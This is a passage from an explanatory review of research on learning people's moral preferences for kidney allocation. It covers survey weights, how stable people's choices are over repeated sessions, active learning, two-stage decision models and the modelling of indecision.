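Respondents who gave the heavy drinkers lower priority may have expected them to benefit less from a kidney, or may have blamed them for their illness. Three of Freedman's co-authors later worked on two experiments that help to separate these motives. In the first, 188 people read about patients who missed out on a kidney, which went to someone else, because of their drinking, drug use, smoking or diet. On a five-point scale, participants rated the patients 0.79 points less responsible for missing out if they had stopped the behaviour after their diagnosis.

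The second experiment, with 445 participants, removed any difference in prognosis. One patient had never drunk heavily, smoked or abused drugs. The other had done one of these things but had stopped, was unlikely to relapse and had the same life expectancy. On average, 71% of participants gave the kidney to the first patient when both patients had known that the behaviour could damage their kidneys. The figure was 70% when the patients hadn't known but could easily have found out, and 62% when they had no easy way of finding out. Most of the other participants chose to decide at random. Many people therefore count past behaviour against a patient even when it doesn't affect the medical benefit.

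Other studies have mixed findings. *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys* reports that many kidney patients had strong misgivings about giving organs to people they considered at fault. Participants in *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* were ambivalent about fault, and some wanted to use it only as a sign of how much a patient would benefit. British patients interviewed for *Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation* repeatedly mentioned dependents but rated them among the least important factors. According to *Israeli Medical Experts’ Knowledge, Attitudes, and Preferences in Allocating Donor Organs*, surveys typically find that the public supports favouring the young, those who will benefit most and those who have waited longest.

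### What respondents knew and what was fair to ask

Skin cancer in remission may sound serious to someone who doesn't know the prognosis. Freedman and colleagues agree that whoever sets the real weights should have expert advice, but they point out that medical training doesn't help much in deciding how much a patient's small children should count. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes an Australian study in which the public gave the highest priority to principles of equity, such as need and waiting time, while health-care professionals ranked the best use of the organs highest. Asking doctors instead of the public would therefore change the values behind the weights as well as the medical knowledge.

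A feature that most people accept may still be unfair. Ten of the 100 people in the first survey said age should not count, yet age had the largest effect. Someone who favours the young can reply that a 30-year-old has had fewer years of life than a 70-year-old. Some people interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) were wary of using features that patients can't control, or non-medical ones such as dependents. Freedman and colleagues rely on their first survey to screen out unacceptable features, though they concede that this cannot remove every bias.

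The law also limits which features an allocation score can use, so public support alone would not be enough to add one. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the US allocation rules, and OPTN (2022) describes a planned waiting-list score whose features align with the National Organ Transplant Act and a federal regulation called the Final Rule.

Critics also argue that denying someone a kidney because of past behaviour punishes them without a hearing. The researchers who studied responsibility answer that a doctor who gives the kidney to another patient in need is helping that patient, and doesn't have to blame or condemn the first. They would treat patients as responsible by default and let them argue for an exception. A sick person would still have to show, for example, that they could not have known the risk.

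The short descriptions are harder to defend. "Five alcoholic drinks per day" leaves out whether the patient knew the risk, although this kind of detail changed people's choices in the later experiment. The survey used only two ages, so its results don't show how people would compare a 45-year-old with a 55-year-old. Respondents were also thinking about a waiting list, whereas every patient in an exchange brings a donor whose kidney will help someone else. The question didn't mention that the scores would mainly affect pairs with hard-to-match blood types. A single session also can't show whether people would give the same answers another day, so *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) used kidney choices that participants had made over two weeks.

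Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange. They want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to help set any weights an exchange adopts. They found that prioritizing some patients mainly affects the underdemanded pairs, and they expect this to hold under a more careful process.

### What real exchanges use

The published rules of the US and UK national exchanges don't use survey scores like these. OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019) sets out points that took effect in October 2019. Each match gets 100 points, plus 0.07 for every day the patient has waited, 100 if the patient joined the programme as a child and 150 if the patient has donated an organ. Patients whose antibodies would attack most donors' kidneys get up to 2,000 more. The revision also cut the points for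 a close tissue match from 200 to 10. The table doesn't include drinking or unrelated illnesses. Freedman and colleagues call the way a committee sets such weights opaque and ad hoc. The table is public, but the notice doesn't explain how the committee chose each number.

The US program picks the set of exchanges with the most points, which may not be the set with the most transplants. Leaving aside other points, a two-way swap that includes a patient with the maximum antibody score is worth 2,200, while a three-way swap of patients without extra points is worth 300. If the two swaps conflict, the program chooses the two-way swap, which means one fewer transplant. The finding that only the order of the scores matters would not hold in such a system.

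The British scheme is closer to Freedman and colleagues' design because it uses its score only to break ties. Under the UK transplant authority's policy, NHSBT's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), the program first maximizes the number of two-way exchanges, counting three-way exchanges that contain one. It then maximizes the total number of transplants and applies two more rules about three-way exchanges before using the score. Patients get 50 points for each earlier quarterly run they took part in, up to 50 for antibodies, up to 15 for tissue match, and three more if the two donors are less than 20 years apart in age. The patient's own age and habits don't count.

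OPTN has consulted people more extensively about the waiting list for kidneys from dead donors, asking the transplant community to weigh features against one another for the planned score. In a January 2025 update, it listed ten features under five goals and was still working with researchers at MIT on the weights.

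## Asking the same kidney question twice: how stable moral choices are

When a Bradley–Terry model gives a patient a 38% chance of being chosen, the figure may reflect a divided public or one person who wavers. Asking each person the same question again can distinguish the two. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to compare 60 pairs of kidney patients a day for ten days and repeated six of the pairs in every session.

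When shown the same controversial case repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time on average, depending on the study. The spread around these averages was 14 to 15 percentage points, so some people hardly ever wavered and others did so often. People changed their answers more on cases they found difficult and took longer to decide. Each study had fewer than 50 participants, enough to show that instability exists but too few to sort people into types.

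Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with far more people. Of 1,410 recruits, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 of those who had at least three valid sessions, including 132 who completed all five. The 404 are probably more patient and attentive than the people who dropped out, so the whole group's choices may be less stable than the study reports.

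Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average and again had 60 comparisons. Eight features described each patient. Six cases appeared twice in every session, so a person who finished the study saw each of them ten times. To stop people recognizing these cases, the program shuffled the order of the features and the side on which each patient appeared. Here are two of the six:

| Feature | Simple case: A | Simple case: B | Hard case: A | Hard case: B |
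|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours after transplant | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Past violent crimes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Morbidly obese | Normal | Normal | Underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 10% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

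In the simple case, only the years of life gained favour A. In the hard case, four features favour each patient.

### How often the answers changed

Keswani and colleagues measure a person's response stability on a case as

$$RS = \frac{\text{times the person chose their more frequent answer}}{\text{times the person saw the case}}.$$

Someone who picks A in eight of ten showings has a response stability of 0.8 and an instability of 0.2. One sentence in the paper describes the fraction the other way round, but the formula and results use this version. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% across the six cases and was higher for cases with more trade-offs.

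These percentages can understate how often two answers to the same question differ. If someone chose A eight times and B twice, their instability is 20%, but two showings picked at random will have different answers 36% of the time. Stability also can't fall below 0.5, and even random answers usually score higher. Someone who tosses a coin for each of ten showings will have a stability of 0.62 on average, or an instability of 38%. An instability of 20% is therefore about halfway between perfect consistency and pure chance.

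Keswani and colleagues looked for what predicts instability. They scored patients with a weighted sum of the patients' features, fitted to each person's answers on the other cases, and called a repeated case difficult for that person if the two patients' scores were close. People were less stable when a case was difficult, when they took longer to answer, and when they spread their attention over more features. From a regression, they estimated that a person who relies equally on four features is 16 percentage points less stable than one who relies on a single feature, other things being equal.

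They conclude that instability is more than random noise, because it follows from how people think about a case. The link between instability and difficulty is weak evidence for this, since the standard model of random error also predicts it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person whose values never change will pick the higher-scoring patient 88% of the time when the scores are 2 points apart, but only 62% of the time when they are 0.5 apart. This person would look much less stable on the harder case without having reconsidered anything. Someone who favours neither patient but has to pick one might also look less stable.

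### When the fitted models disagree

A person can also change how they decide without giving a different answer to any of the six cases. To detect this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each person's answers from each session. They then ran the models from two sessions on 10,000 random comparisons and computed

$$MS = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}.$$

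Here $p_{\text{observed}}$ is the share of comparisons on which the two models agree, and $p_{\text{chance}}$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the models agree on 80% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12). The level of instability is hard to interpret because 60 answers don't determine eight weights exactly, so two models fitted to a person whose judgements haven't changed will still disagree on some comparisons. The decline is more informative because this kind of error doesn't depend on the time between sessions.

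Response stability and model stability were strongly related, with a correlation of 0.65. Part of that is to be expected, because erratic answers produce erratic estimates. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure and looked at how each group's models changed:

| Answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features at first and fewer later |
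| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features and then relied on fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Relied on many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Relied on the most features, and their weights shifted most |

The researchers infer three mechanisms from this table. People in the first two groups simplified how they decided, giving more and more weight to the feature they already cared about most. People in the third group kept a complicated way of deciding and applied it inconsistently. People in the last group either treated each case afresh or answered partly at random, and they answered faster than the third group.

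The evidence for simplification is the most direct, though the trends are modest (correlations of −0.23 and −0.19 between session number and a measure of how many features people used). For the last group, the paper reports a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the shift in feature weights. A high correlation is to be expected here, because the shift is a running total of squared changes and can only rise from one session to the next, even if the changes are estimation error. This group differs from the others in how large its total was.

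### What instability does to prediction

Keswani and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network on each participant's own answers and tested them on answers they had held back. They also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on half of everybody's answers, pooled. The error rate was higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both, by 0.16 with the network based on the Bradley–Terry model and by 0.05 with GPT-2. The "5-16%" in the paper's introduction therefore means percentage points. GPT-2 made more errors than the personal networks in every group, so its smaller gap is not a reason to prefer pooling.

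Much of the gap arises because people don't always repeat their answers. If someone gives their usual answer to a case 80% of the time, a model that gives one fixed answer can be right at most 80% of the time. The same limit affects the earlier figures on predictive accuracy. A food-donation model predicted 83% of a participant's new answers, but the participant might not have repeated some of the 17% it got wrong.

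Errors that grow over time are better evidence of change, because steady randomness would hurt predictions equally in every session. For people unstable on both measures, networks trained on one session did slowly worse the further ahead they had to predict, and the trend was clear for three of the four training sessions. In a regression for networks trained on the first session, the error starts at about 24% for this group and 14% for people stable on both measures. If the regression uses natural logarithms, it implies that between the tenth and the 240th later question, the error rises by about four percentage points for the unstable group and two for the stable group. Even this rise could reflect people answering more carelessly as the study went on, without any change in their values.

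### Reflection, fatigue or no view at all

Suppose a participant first gives priority to patients with children, and a week later thinks that dependents shouldn't count. A program that acts for her could follow the earlier view, the later one, an average of the two, or neither. The average would give dependents half their original weight, which she didn't think was right at either time.

If she changed her mind because the earlier cases made her see that childless patients were losing out through no fault of their own, her later view should count for more. If she was tired and had stopped reading that line of the table, her earlier view should. If she was answering at random about dependents all along, neither week's answers should count for more, and pooling them gives the best estimate of any steady tendency she has. If both views came from haste, a designer might want the answers she would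 give when rested and informed, which she has not yet given.

Response stability can't separate these possibilities, partly because it ignores the order of the answers. A participant who chooses A five times and then B five times scores 0.5, as does one who alternates between A and B. The study's design allows a better test because each case appeared twice per session. Answers should differ more often across sessions than within one if people change their minds between sessions, but equally often if they waver. The stability formula pools both kinds of pair, but the researchers have published their data, so others could make the comparison.

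Even if participants' choices clearly changed between sessions, the choices alone would not show why. Keswani and colleagues give the example of participants who came to rely on fewer features. Mental fatigue may have led them to concentrate only on what mattered most to them. Or they may have still been working out their preferences about an unfamiliar decision, starting with a complicated approach and settling on a simpler one. Either process would produce the same choices. The researchers call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices, and they want future studies to collect people's reasons as well.

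Consistent answers can come from a shortcut that leaves out things a person says they care about, rather than from a considered view. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these ratings and the fitted weights was largest for people with stable answers, apparently because they said many features mattered but relied on only a few. The difference between groups was at the edge of statistical significance and did not appear when participants ranked the features instead.

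Another possibility is that the person had no preference. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's survey answers on political issues bore little relation to their earlier answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers of language models ignore this problem when they train on human ratings. In one data set they examined, one person rated an identical exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such *non-attitudes* from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

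Of 44 repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points, they classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They based this partly on whether the content of the exchange gave anyone a reason to prefer one rating to another. By that standard, most inconsistent choices between kidney patients would count as constructed preferences, because the patients' features give people many reasons on both sides.

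Ghafouri and colleagues object that noise models treat an answer with no view behind it in the same way as an answer that depends on the wording, though the first should get less weight and the second needs a better question. Their objection extends to richer noise models, such as those that estimate a separate error rate for each person. They accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference.

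Dropping unstable people can also change the results. In a second data set, in which people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent judgements tend to be more lenient. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. A kidney programme that excluded inconsistent people could therefore change its priorities as well as reduce noise in its data.

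Each explanation also calls for a different way of fitting the model. If people are still learning what they think, it makes sense to give their recent answers more weight, but this discounts good data from people who are merely erratic. Methods that tolerate random errors are better suited to erratic people, but may treat a sincere change of mind as a mistake. Keswani and colleagues point out that existing methods assume one kind of change, while their single data set seems to contain several.

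### Letting a program choose the next question

Researchers who can ask only a few questions often use active learning, in which a program picks each new comparison based on the answers so far. Suppose they want to find how many extra years of life a respondent would trade for one dependent, and they know only that the number is between 0 and 16. The first comparison is between a patient with one dependent and a patient with none who would gain eight more years. If the respondent picks the second patient, her number is below eight, and the next comparison uses four years. Each answer halves the range, whereas a question picked at random might use 14 years, which would add no information because her number is already known to be below eight.

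But the method relies on the early answers. Suppose the program has narrowed the range to between two and four years, and the respondent then decides that a dependent is worth ten. Its questions stay within that range, she keeps favouring the patient with the dependent, and the estimate rises to four and stops. A careless answer to the first question would cause a similar error. Random questions would eventually include some near ten.

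Practical programs allow for contradictions, so they can recover from them, but it takes time. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) measured how much in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, testing two methods on simulated people. One picks the comparison closest to a tie under its current model. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks many possible models and picks the comparison expected to reveal the most about which is right. Each simulated person answered 5 to 50 questions about patients with 3 to 15 features, and the researchers scored the resulting model on 1,000 new comparisons.

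| What the simulated person did | Bayesian method compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Changed weights after 10 questions, with 5 features | Fell behind at first, then overtook within about 10 to 20 questions |
| Changed weights after 20 or 30 questions, with 10 features | Often no better or worse, up to question 50 |
| Kept the same weights but made errors on close cases | Better, even with large errors |
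| Drew slightly different weights for every question | About the same at almost every noise level |
| Followed if-then rules instead of a weighted sum | No better or worse with few features, slightly better with many |
| Used features that the program didn't know about | Smaller advantage the more features were missing |

The method based on near-ties generally performed worse. A late change does the most harm when there are many features, because the program has by then recorded many answers that no longer apply. The last two rows cover cases where the program wrongly describes how the person decides, since she may be using rules of thumb. If no weighted sum fits her decisions, the question that best distinguishes between weighted sums may reveal little about her.

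In the kidney studies, active learning is worth using if people have fixed values and make mistakes on close cases, but it offers almost no advantage over random questions if their weights vary from one question to the next. Participants who were unstable on both measures, the largest group in the later study, look more like people with varying weights, although estimation error could make people with fixed values look similar. The simulations change a person's weights all at once, whereas real participants seem to have drifted.

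Designers can make active learning more robust by discounting early answers or allowing for interactions between features. But as Keswani and colleagues acknowledge, most such fixes require knowing in advance how a respondent will depart from the model. A program that chooses only the most informative new comparison is also unlikely to repeat an old one. Reserving a few questions for repeats, as both kidney studies did, would make the survey slightly less efficient but would show the designer when a respondent's answers have become inconsistent.

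## How people say they choose between patients, and models built from those accounts

Choices alone could not show why some participants in the kidney studies came to rely on fewer features. Researchers can also ask people how they decide. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024. The interviewees imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. They said which features of a patient should count, then thought aloud while making three pairwise comparisons.

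The first comparison was between two patients who differed on two features the participant had just called relevant, with each feature favouring a different patient. The other two comparisons came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which people had often changed their answers to them. In one, fourteen participants chose patient A, who had one more dependent, would gain five more years of life and had a normal weight, over patient B, who could work longer hours and had waited two years longer. In the other, twelve chose A, who had a dependent, had waited longer and would gain ten years, over B, who had no dependents and would gain twenty.

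### What people described

Many participants used heuristics, strategies that ignore some information to make a decision quicker or easier. Half of them applied a threshold to some feature or transformed it in another way. Three considered whether a patient had dependents, but not how many. One of these three explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent, and did not want to weigh one against the other. Four counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years. The interviewers had told everyone that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, which probably influenced this threshold.

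Most participants also ignored working hours, and seven disregarded differences they thought too small, such as two years on the waiting list. One put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the two patients were close on that measure.

Participants used different methods for hard cases. Four gave each patient points. In the first shared comparison, one of them gave A three points (for dependents, years of life and weight) and B two (for working hours and waiting time). Others decided on a single feature. In the second shared comparison, two participants who did this picked different patients. One chose the patient who would gain more years of life, while the other thought the pros and cons cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longer.

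The weight of a feature could also depend on other features. Two participants said that child dependents matter only when the children are young, or when the patient is young enough for that to be likely. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other respects.

Four people changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining it. One said that working hours shouldn't count, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed doubt about their decisions, and some wanted more information about the patients. Twenty interviews can show that people use such rules, but they are weak evidence of how common each rule is.

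### Would people mind if an AI decided differently?

At the end, the interviewers asked whether AI could help with these decisions. Thirteen participants thought it could be useful, and 17 urged caution and wanted substantial human oversight. The question didn't mention that an AI might make the same choices as a person by a different process, but one participant worried that AIs "don't have my thought process". Three others suspected themselves of bias, for example towards patients with children, so they hoped an AI would be more objective.

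Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, asked 150 Americans which of three equally accurate kinds of AI they preferred in each of 16 areas. One couldn't explain its decisions, one explained them accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one explained them accurately and reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person". A clear majority preferred the AI with human-like reasoning in five areas, including medical allocation, bail and advice on moral dilemmas. People cared much less about human-like reasoning for predicting the weather or scheduling meetings.

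The descriptions favoured this result, since few people would choose something foreign over a thoughtful, informed person. Many respondents explained their preference by saying they wanted to know how the AI reached its answer, but the unfamiliar AI would also have told them this.

A later, better-designed question asked participants to rank six systems for allocating kidneys, all equally good at matching the decisions they would make with enough time and information. They generally ranked an AI that reasoned as they did, but which they couldn't modify, above one that reasoned differently but was easy to understand and modify. So similarity seems to matter for its own sake, at least when people imagine the choice. However, its importance rose less with the stakes than that of some other qualities. On a scale from 0 to 5, the importance of deciding as the participant would was 0.37 points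 higher for high-stakes decisions than for low-stakes ones, compared with increases of 0.80 for clear explanations and 0.76 for correcting the participant's own systematic errors.

### Why one weight per dependent misses a threshold

Suppose a respondent adds one point for a patient who has dependents, regardless of number, and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. She then picks a patient with one dependent over an otherwise identical patient with none 73% of the time. If two patients differ only in that one has one dependent and the other has four, she is equally likely to pick either.

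A linear model multiplies the number of dependents by a weight. If the weight is 1, it correctly predicts her choice between none and one, but it gives the patient with four dependents a 95% chance against the patient with one. If the weight is 0, it gets that comparison right and misses that she cares about dependents at all. Fitting the weight to equal numbers of the three possible comparisons gives about 0.18, which is wrong everywhere:

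| Dependents | How often she picks the patient with more | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | 73% | 55% |
| 4 against 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 4 against 0 | 73% | 68% |

Collecting more answers would not help. A modeller who knew about the threshold could replace the number of dependents with a yes-or-no feature, but that would be wrong for someone to whom each additional child matters, so the model has to learn the transformation separately for each person.

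### Editing the features before comparing them

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, which they revised for publication in 2026, propose a model with two stages. In the first, an *editing rule* transforms each feature. It might leave years of life as they are, give each extra year less value than the last, ignore working hours, or turn the number of dependents into "none" or "any". In the second, a fixed rule compares the edited patients. This could be tallying, which counts the features that favour each patient, or the Bradley–Terry rule. With the latter, the model is

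$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i h_i(a_i) - \sum_i h_i(b_i)\Big).$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two patients' values on feature $i$, $h_i$ is the editing rule for that feature, and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. For the respondent above, $h$ is 0 for no dependents and 1 for any other number. An editing rule can also depend on another feature. For example, years of life can count differently for patients with and without dependents.

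Cousins and colleagues derive the model from five axioms, which are conditions on how a person's choices fit together:

- The order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
- The probability of choosing A over C can be worked out from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C.
- For any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is some other patient against whom the first would be chosen with that probability.
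- The effect of changing two features can be worked out from the effect of changing each one alone.
- A weaker alternative to the previous condition requires this only for features outside a chosen set, such as dependents, which may alter how the others count.

The first three axioms imply that every patient has a single score and that the probability of choosing one patient over another is an S-shaped function of the difference between their scores. If the curve is logistic and a person chooses A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, they must choose A over C 88% of the time. Adding the fourth axiom makes the score a sum of separately edited features. Replacing the fourth axiom with the fifth gives a decision tree that splits patients by the chosen features and uses a different sum on each branch.

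The model reduces to logistic regression, the usual model with one weight per feature, under two stronger assumptions, that the curve is logistic and that each editing rule multiplies its feature by a constant. The threshold on dependents violates the second assumption.

Some of the heuristics people described don't fit the axioms, though. Tallying can go round in a circle, as majority voting can:

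| Patient | Dependents | Years of life gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 6 |

Patient A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three features. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Ignoring small differences causes a similar problem. Someone who disregards gaps of up to two years treats waits of two and four years as equal, and waits of four and six years as equal, but still distinguishes two from six. An editing rule that gave two and four years the same score, and four and six years the same score, would also have to give two and six the same score.

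Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes violate the axioms. They intend the axioms to describe how a person would ideally want to decide, rather than how the person does decide.

### How well the two-stage model predicts

To test the model, Cousins and colleagues used choices from the two kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues, which had 15 and 40 participants. They removed repeated comparisons, which left more than 300 answers per person on average. They also simulated five decision-makers with known rules and generated 1,000 choices for each. For each real or simulated person, they fitted the models to 70% of the answers and predicted the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits.

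| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, logistic curve | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |

With real people, the new model was no better than logistic regression in one study and one percentage point better in the other, which is too small a difference to show that it is closer to how they think. The results do show that a readable model can predict as well as a neural network. The clearer gain on the simulated people is less surprising, because the researchers gave them the kinds of rules the model was designed to learn. A standard additive model, which also fits a separate curve for each feature, reached 88% on them.

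The example with dependents suggests why accuracy hardly changed. In the first study, patients had zero, one or two dependents. A linear weight would correctly predict that our respondent favours a patient with one or two over a patient with none. She has no preference between one and two, so neither prediction would be wrong there. The linear model would therefore predict most of her choices even though it describes her reasons wrongly. People also sometimes answer the same question differently, so 90% may be close to the best any model can do.

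The fitted editing rules are more informative. One simulated person gave one point to the patient who would gain more years of life, one to any patient with dependents and one to any patient who had waited more than six years, with random noise added to the difference in points. The fitted curves rose sharply at one dependent and after six years, where this rule adds points. The model's accuracy was 76%, compared with 74% for logistic regression and 68% for a decision tree. Because of the noise, even a perfect copy of the rule would predict only 84% of choices correctly when the patients were one point apart.

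The model did better than both logistic regression and the neural network on four of the five simulated people. The exception was the one who tallied the features, the heuristic that can produce circular preferences.

For one real participant in the first study, the model learned that the first dependent mattered much more than the second, that past crimes hardly mattered, and that years of life mattered only for patients without dependents. It predicted 78% of this person's answers, two percentage points more than logistic regression. But for a real person, the curves cannot be checked against a known rule, and Cousins and colleagues say that user studies are still needed to test whether people understand and trust such models.

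### Should a model follow the process as well as the answers?

The process matters partly because a model may have to decide cases unlike those in the survey. If the survey includes only patients with up to two dependents, the best linear weight for our respondent is about 0.49. Between a patient with five dependents and a patient with one, the linear model would give the first an 88% chance of being chosen, although she has no preference between them. The two-stage model learns a score for each value it has seen, so it has no score for five dependents until someone recognizes that the score depends only on whether a patient has any dependents. Cousins and colleagues tested their model on the same kinds of patients they had fitted it to, so they have not shown that it generalizes better.

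Another argument is that kidney allocation has no agreed right answer to test a model against, so a person who wants to check the model has to look at how it decides. An explanation added to a neural network afterwards may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues also cite a study in which dermatologists trusted a diagnostic program more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. This may be a good reason to use familiar reasoning, but that trust could be misplaced if the program and the doctor make the same mistake.

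Critics reply that trust should depend mainly on performance, and that people's accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable. In an influential paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often make up such explanations after the fact. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people described their reasoning more accurately than that argument suggests. Their participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each with nine features, and then reported how much each feature had influenced them. On average, the correlation between the weights a person reported and those fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices estimated these weights less accurately than the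 person did, so participants weren't just inferring their reasons from what they had chosen.

Participants were less accurate about which heuristics they had used, though still better than chance. People also have little reason to deceive themselves about a kitchen, whereas someone who chose to give a kidney to the thinner patient may find it harder to admit why. In the kidney interviews, most participants said their method was best described as weighing features and adding or comparing the weights, but they couldn't give precise weights, and many had reasoned with thresholds. Some also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. The interviewers found the reasons people gave during the comparisons more revealing than these later summaries.

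Choices alone can't show which process a person used, because different processes can produce the same choices. Suppose every feature is either present or absent. One person looks at dependents first, then at whether the patient has waited a long time, then at whether the patient is healthy, and stops at the first difference. Another adds four points for dependents, two for a long wait and one for good health. They will always choose the same patient, since four is more than two plus one, and two is more than one. The two-stage model would describe both of them as adding points. A model can correctly describe how people treat each feature, such as the threshold on dependents, and still misdescribe how they combine the features.

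Even a correct description of how someone decides may include things the person would rather change. The participant who treated all parents alike gave a moral reason for it, but someone else might use the same threshold only because comparing numbers of children is tiring. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues want AI to reason as people would with enough time and information, and they suggest showing users where their choices conflict with their stated reasons. Their example is a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity but consistently favours graduates of elite universities. The program would ask her whether to change the model or her decision. Researchers could similarly show a respondent who uses the threshold two patients, one with one child and the other with four, and ask whether she means to treat them alike.

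## What forced choices between two options leave out

Most of the kidney surveys made participants choose between two patients, however torn they felt. Anyone who fits a model to these answers assumes that people can always answer the question, and that their answers about single cases are enough to show how they want a decision rule to work.

### Letting people flip a coin

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when people can decline to choose in *Indecision Modeling*. They showed two groups of Mechanical Turk workers the same 15 pairs of kidney patients, described by age, drinking and number of child dependents. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient from each pair. The 62 people in the other could also answer "flip a coin", which they did 30% of the time.

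Modellers often count a coin flip as half a vote for each patient, assuming that undecided people would otherwise choose at random. If so, the more popular patient in each pair should have received 77% of the votes in the group that had to choose. Discarding the coin flips gives a prediction of 89%. The actual share was 83%, which is consistent with about 70% of the people who wanted to flip a coin picking the more popular patient when they had to choose. Both predictions were off by a statistically significant margin, but the test treats all the answers as independent even though each participant gave 15.

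On one pair of patients, 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did, while 54 of the 60 who couldn't chose the same patient. Undecided people therefore seem to lean one way, but the lean may be very slight. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who have to choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. A program that learned from the forced answers and always picked the higher-scoring patient would turn down the heavier drinker every time, because of a difference that most people would rather not act on.

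It is less clear what a program should do with the coin flips. Some participants may have thought a lottery was the fair way to decide, in which case the program should hold one. Others may have wanted to avoid responsibility for a hard decision, which doesn't show that they would object to someone else making it. The answer "Flip a coin" doesn't distinguish these motives. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which put similar comparisons to language models, also tried wordings such as "Both patients deserve the kidney".

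### Five models of indecision

McElfresh and colleagues turned several explanations of indecision into formulas. In each, the two patients and the coin all get a score, and the person's probability of giving an answer rises with its score:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A}+e^{S_B}+e^{S_0}}.$$

Here $S_0$ is the coin's score. In the small-difference model, $S_A$ is $u(A)-u(B)$, $S_B$ is $u(B)-u(A)$, and $S_0$ is a fixed threshold $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1 and A is 0.5 points better than B, the person picks A 33% of the time, picks B 12% of the time and flips the coin 55% of the time. If A is 2 points better, the person flips the coin only 27% of the time. Raising both $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ by 2 points doesn't change these probabilities, but in another model it makes a coin flip more likely, because the person finds it hard to turn away either of two strong candidates.

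A larger survey tested the formulas. Each participant saw 40 random pairs, and the researchers fitted every model to 20 of the answers and tested it on the other 20. They left out 26 people who could have flipped a coin but never did. The table shows how many people each model fitted best:

| Model | Coin allowed (106 people) | Choice forced (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided when the patients' scores are close | 29 | 26 |
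| Undecided when the scores are far apart | 11 | 31 |
| Undecided when both scores are low | 8 | 1 |
| Undecided when both scores are high | 22 | 1 |
| Undecided unless one patient is better on every feature | 0 | 2 |
| Standard logistic model | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

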